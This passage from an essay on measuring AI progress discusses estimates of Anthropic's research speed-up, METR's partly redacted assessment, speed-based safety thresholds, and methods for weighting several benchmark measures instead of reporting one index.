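How much a productivity gain speeds up progress is also disputed. Forecasting AI Futures reports that Anthropic thinks it would take a productivity gain of around 40 times to double the speed of progress, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a fourfold gain to speed up progress by 1.75 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a 12-fold gain speeds it up 1.6 times by Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 times by Greenblatt's, so the speed-up would be uncertain even if the employees were right about their own productivity.

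Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the dispute.

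Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. The second reason has some force if faster progress is the danger, but it also gives a company the most reason to withhold its strongest evidence about its own acceleration.

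### A safety rule that depends on a slope

These estimates matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on the speed of progress. Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

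It makes sense to use a speed as a trigger because safety work takes time. If each model arrives in half the time, developers have less time to test it before it helps build the next one. A capability score alone would not show that models were arriving faster. Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity, by contrast, would stop developers at a particular level, however quickly they reached it.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly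 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusions about this kind of risk, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold. The company based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models, and said it was evaluating the implications.

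The result can depend on how such a rule is worded. If the threshold refers to the total speed-up, METR's estimate of about two roughly meets it. If it refers only to the part that AI causes, a total of 1.9 with an 80% share for AI gives about 1.7, below the threshold. At that share, the total would have to reach 2.25 for AI's part to reach two.

The rule also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose a company compares each year with the one before. If the rate of progress doubles and stays there, the ratio is two in the first year and one in the second, even though progress is still twice as fast as before. A fixed baseline avoids this, but someone has to choose it, and a developer that was behind during the baseline period will reach the threshold sooner once it starts to catch up. The policy also has to specify what happens when the company changes its index, since a new index can move the ratio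 across the threshold without any change in the research.

A change in slope also takes time to detect. If the rate doubles from 15.5 points a year, a model released one month later will be only 1.3 points above the old trend, and one released after three months about 4 points above. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points in each direction, so a single model's score could hardly show the change much before three months. By then, the developer would have made as much progress as it used to make in six months. Using forecasts for unfinished models, as Anthropic's filing does, can shorten the delay, but it makes the decision depend more on the company's judgement.

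No method is likely to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the rule has to specify what to do when the evidence is consistent with values on both sides of the threshold. METR's interval for the index, for example, is 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would have to take precautions on this evidence if the rule requires them unless it can show that the speed-up is below two. It would not have to if the rule requires them only once the evidence shows that the speed-up is above two. The first version will sometimes impose security measures too early, which costs money and slows research. The second will sometimes impose them too late, after someone has stolen a model or a fault has passed into its successors. The first version is better when late precautions do much more harm than early ones.

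## Reporting several measures instead of one

With a single measure, people who disagree about whether Anthropic's speed-up is 1.97 or 2 are at least arguing about the same quantity. Anyone who wants to replace that measure with several has to explain how people would decide questions like this.

### The argument for a single number

Someone who spends thirty seconds on a new model's results can't absorb forty rows, and a journalist with room for one sentence will pick a row if the report gives no total. One objection to this case for a total is that the table needn't be long, because many rows are redundant. Sha and Zhao found that the 20 categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software tools, amount to 7 distinct groups. The 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro rank models almost identically, so a report could drop most of them without losing much information.

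Readers of a short table still weight its rows, though they don't state the weights. A reader who counts how many rows improved weights them all equally, and one who reads only the top two gives the rest a weight of zero. The person who lays out the table also influences the weighting, since five rows on coding and one on security will make coding look more important. Nobody else can check a reader's weights, as they could if an index builder had published them.

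Single benchmarks also stop being useful within a few years, so a long series has to join several tests together. This is a good reason to join tests of the same skill, but not to join coding tests to mathematics tests. Epoch AI could publish a separate linked scale for each skill, but there is a shortage of data. The ECI uses 41 benchmarks and requires at least four informative scores per model. A model that has taken a fifth of the tests has about eight scores. Dividing them among four scales leaves two for each, too few to place the model on any of them. Separate scales might still work for the leading models, which evaluators test more often.

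Another argument for a single measure is that decisions require a ranking, but most don't require a complete one, since a buyer only has to pick one model. Sometimes models can also be ranked without weighting the measures. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measurements. In 1,426 of them, the measurements disagreed in an orderly enough way on all 57 subjects for majority voting to produce a ranking.

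In the other cases, the buyer has to give up some of one thing to get more of another, and her choice implies an exchange rate even if she doesn't state it. Cost aside, anyone who prefers the new model in the invented example is acting as if coding deserves more than a third of the weight. If an official approves that model in March and rejects one with the same gains and losses in June, she has used two different rates, and written weights would have exposed the inconsistency.

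The last argument concerns agreements between competitors. Developers who promise to stop at the same point need a shared definition of it, but not necessarily a single measure. A limit on a total lets them trade one ability for another. If the limit is an equally weighted average of 60 across mathematics and hacking, a model that scores 70 in mathematics and 50 in hacking is at the limit, and so is a far more dangerous model that scores 40 and 80. Developers could agree on a separate maximum for each ability, much like a veto rule. Each maximum is one more thing to negotiate and test, but that is a small burden compared with the danger a limit is meant to prevent.

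### Separate scales

The most direct alternative is to report each result separately. In 2025, the OECD published nine AI Capability Indicators, which cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, experts describe five levels for each ability, from problems that AI has already solved (level 1) to everything people can do (level 5). They then look for the highest level at which AI performs reliably, using tests where they exist and their own judgement otherwise. The OECD placed AI between level 2 and level 3 across the nine scales.

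Because the scales describe human abilities, non-specialists can understand them, and they don't need replacing each time models improve. The OECD suggests that reaching level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a standard for human-level general intelligence. This standard needs no weights, because strength on one scale can't make up for weakness on another.

However, the OECD's updates are slow and its scales are coarse. It settled its ratings in November 2024 and planned the first update for the beginning of 2026. METR's time horizons recently grew about tenfold in that amount of time. Each scale also has only five levels, so a model can improve a lot without reaching the next one. Each rating describes the best that AI in general can do, so there may be no single system that matches all nine ratings.

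People may also recombine separate scales into a single measure. In 2026, the OECD combined its nine indicators into an AI Capability Gap index, which compares what AI can do with what each occupation requires. AI was closest to meeting the requirements of routine administrative work and furthest from meeting those of jobs that depend on contextual judgement and understanding people. This is useful to know, but any total across the nine scales requires deciding how much a one-level shortfall in, say, language counts relative to one in manipulation.

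### A profile beside a total

A compromise is to publish a total alongside its components. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities are organised, and weights each at 10%. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects that equal weights aren't neutral and suggests the alternative weights in the last column. The scores are percentages of the maximum for each ability, and the bottom row applies Reynolds's weights to them.

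| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Reynolds's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | 13% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 | 14% |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | 12% |
| Long-term memory, storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory, retrieval | 40 | 40 | 7% |
| Vision | 0 | 40 | 8% |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 | 8% |
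| Speed | 30 | 30 | 6% |
| Total, equal weights | 27 | 57 | |
| Total, Reynolds's weights | 30 | 64 | |

GPT-5's total score is about twice GPT-4's, but both models scored zero for storing new information in long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total "could be misleading" because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to retain anything it learned. They recommend publishing the score for each ability as well.

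Reynolds argues that being unable to store memories is worse than most weaknesses, because a slow system can still learn over time, whereas one that can't store anything can't build on experience. Yet the suggested weights, which come largely from how closely each ability is associated with general intelligence in people, give memory storage 7% instead of 10%, so a model that stored nothing but was perfect at everything else would score 93 instead of 90. Reynolds calls these weights a starting point and wants evaluators to publish both totals, with a range for the one that uses the suggested weights.

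Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary average and replaces it with a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The generalized mean is the ordinary average when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p is −1. Lower values of p make weaknesses count for more. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58 (a point above the published total) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

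This measure depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. Replacing them with one point out of 100 would give about 39. Fourati also notes that 24 is close to the 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because easier puzzles would have produced higher scores without any change to the model.

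With a profile, people can also disagree about the individual scores. Developers partly make up for models' missing long-term memory by letting them reread very long documents. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count this as memory, but a customer who only wants the job done might. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave people to do their own grading, so two people may publish different profiles of the same model.

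### Listing the undominated models

An evaluator who wants to avoid weights can list the models that no other model dominates, as a cost–performance frontier does for two measures. This removes the models nobody should choose and leaves the rest unranked.

The list of undominated models gets longer as the evaluator adds measures. If ten models have results that are unrelated from one measure to the next, on average about 3 of them are undominated on two measures, 5 on three and 8 on five. Success scores tend to rise together, so real lists may be shorter, but adding cost or security as a measure can lengthen them again.

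A model can also stay on the list by being the best on one measure, however unimportant. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so no model that ever answered wrongly could dominate it. The developer of a weak model therefore has a reason to ask the evaluator to add a measure that favors that model.

### A range of acceptable weights

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on the lowest and highest weight they would accept for each component. The evaluator then calls a model better only if its index is higher across the whole range of accepted weights. Checking the ends of the range, or its corners when several weights vary, is enough because the difference between two models' scores changes linearly with the weights.

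In the invented example without cost, the change in the index is 30a − 10, where a is the weight of coding. If the group accepts any weight from 25% to 50%, the change ranges from −2.5 to +5, so the group should report it as "undetermined". An evaluator who used equal weights would report no change. That is a stronger claim, because it means the gains and losses cancel exactly.

Narrower agreement would settle the question:

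| Accepted weight for coding | Change in the index | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | −2.5 to +5 | Undetermined |
| 25% to 30% | −2.5 to −1 | Worse |
| 35% to 50% | +0.5 to +5 | Better |

The group only has to decide whether the weight on coding should be above or below a third. That means deciding whether 20 more completed coding tasks per hundred are worth 10 more bad citations and 10 more successful attacks per hundred, which people may find easier to discuss than percentages. The developer could also settle the matter by improving the model. If sound citations returned to 95%, and the other two components still shared the remaining weight equally, the change would range from +1.25 to +7.5, so the new model would be better throughout the original range of weights.

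The same method works on published results. *StoreBench*, the simulated shop, scores models on business results, reliability and continuity. Its top four models keep their order under every mixture of the three weightings its researchers tried. Lower in the ranking, Gemini 3.8 Flash led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.014 when reliability had a weight of 20%, and trailed by 0.011 when the weight was 40%. With continuity fixed at 10%, the two tie at a reliability weight of about 31%. A shopkeeper who would accept any reliability weight from 35% to 40% can therefore prefer Sol without choosing an exact weight.

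Often only part of a ranking stays the same when the weights change. In *Dual Exam* (2026), which tests AI agents, GPT-6 Astra came first whether every task or each of four domains counted equally, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from sixth to second when the domains counted equally. An evaluator could report which model came first and leave second place undecided. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* does something similar, listing which parts of its ranking change with the weights and which don't. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) develops a more general version of this method that compares whole distributions under limits on the weights.

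The verdict depends on the range of weights the group allows, however. If the group accepts every positive weight, the evaluator can rank two models only when one does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. A member who wants to prevent any verdict can therefore insist on extreme limits. A narrower range may give a clear answer because it excludes someone's reasonable view. In *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive*, the leader stays first across 512 weightings, but this shows only that it leads within the set the researchers chose to try.

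The range also doesn't account for chance differences in the scores, so the evaluator still needs ordinary margins of error. If the result is "undetermined", a company deciding whether to switch models needs a default, such as keeping the old one, and the outcome in close cases depends on which default it chooses.

### Weights for a stated purpose

People who want a model for different jobs may not need to agree on one set of weights. An evaluator can publish the component scores and let users set their own weights. In the invented example, a programmer who puts 70% of the weight on coding gets a gain of 11 points, while a historian who puts 10% on it gets a loss of 7. Each result is useful to the person who chose the weights, but neither is a general measure of AI progress.

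Many users won't know what weights they want. The OECD avoids asking them by starting from descriptions of occupations and their tasks. The same ratings can then give different results for different jobs. The OECD finds that some occupations are most exposed to AI that handles language and reasoning, and others to robotics.

Users who keep the default weights are still relying on the index builder's judgment. Salespeople can also exploit the method by putting enough weight on the one component where their model is best to rank it first. And people who choose their own weights have little reason to count harm to others, such as the time reviewers spend looking for references that a model invented. User-chosen weights are therefore better suited to deciding which model to buy than to making decisions about public safety.

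### Who should choose the weights?

Some disagreements about weights are about facts. Reynolds would like researchers to weaken a model's abilities one at a time and measure how much its other abilities decline. This could show whether long-term memory is a bottleneck, and AI researchers are the right people to find out. But no experiment can show how many completed coding tasks make up for one successful attack on a customer, and AI experts have no special authority on that question. Customers, and outsiders who could be harmed, should have a say in which weights are acceptable.

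It also matters when researchers choose the measures. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits *A Definition of AGI* with taking its ten abilities from an existing theory, because this prevents anyone from quietly dropping an ability after seeing how a model performs. But it distinguishes the theory from later decisions about adapting the tests to AI, weighting them and certifying the results. Decades of research on human abilities may support the list of ten, but that research doesn't show that each ability should count for 10% of the total score.

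### Developers train towards what counts

Weights can also affect which abilities future models have. Suppose a month of work could raise either a model's coding score by 4 points or its score for sound citations by 6. If coding has a weight of 40% and citations 20%, the coding work adds 1.6 points to the index and the citation work adds 1.2. A developer that wants a higher index will work on coding, although it could improve citations faster. If the two had equal weights, it would work on citations. This influence on developers is useful if the weights match what people need.

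A test score becomes a problem when developers can raise it without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material similar or identical to the tests. They advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use new ones of the same kind. It is hard to tell how much this training inflates scores. The ECI's developers found only weak signs that models did better on tests that companies publicise, but six of the ten linking tests in Zhu's price index gave suspicious results.

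Artificial Analysis uses private tests, including AutomationBench-AA, which it runs with the software company Zapier on 657 hidden tasks. Hiding the tasks makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but they can still train on similar work, which is fine if customers want that work done. Hiding the tasks also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

Developers can also optimize for a benchmark's scoring rule. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each completed objective, but a task scores zero if the model breaks a guardrail (a rule about what it must not do). A developer therefore can't raise a task's score by having the model complete more objectives at the expense of the rules. Astra scored 68.5% by this method, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 66.7%. But Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of the tasks, and the next model, Claude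 Fable 5.1, did so on 32.1%. The Intelligence Index counts the first score. A company that needs finished work would care more about the second, but a developer aiming only at the index has less reason to improve it.

Publishing both scores makes this kind of targeting easier to see. Frequently changing the tests makes them harder to target, but each change also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.
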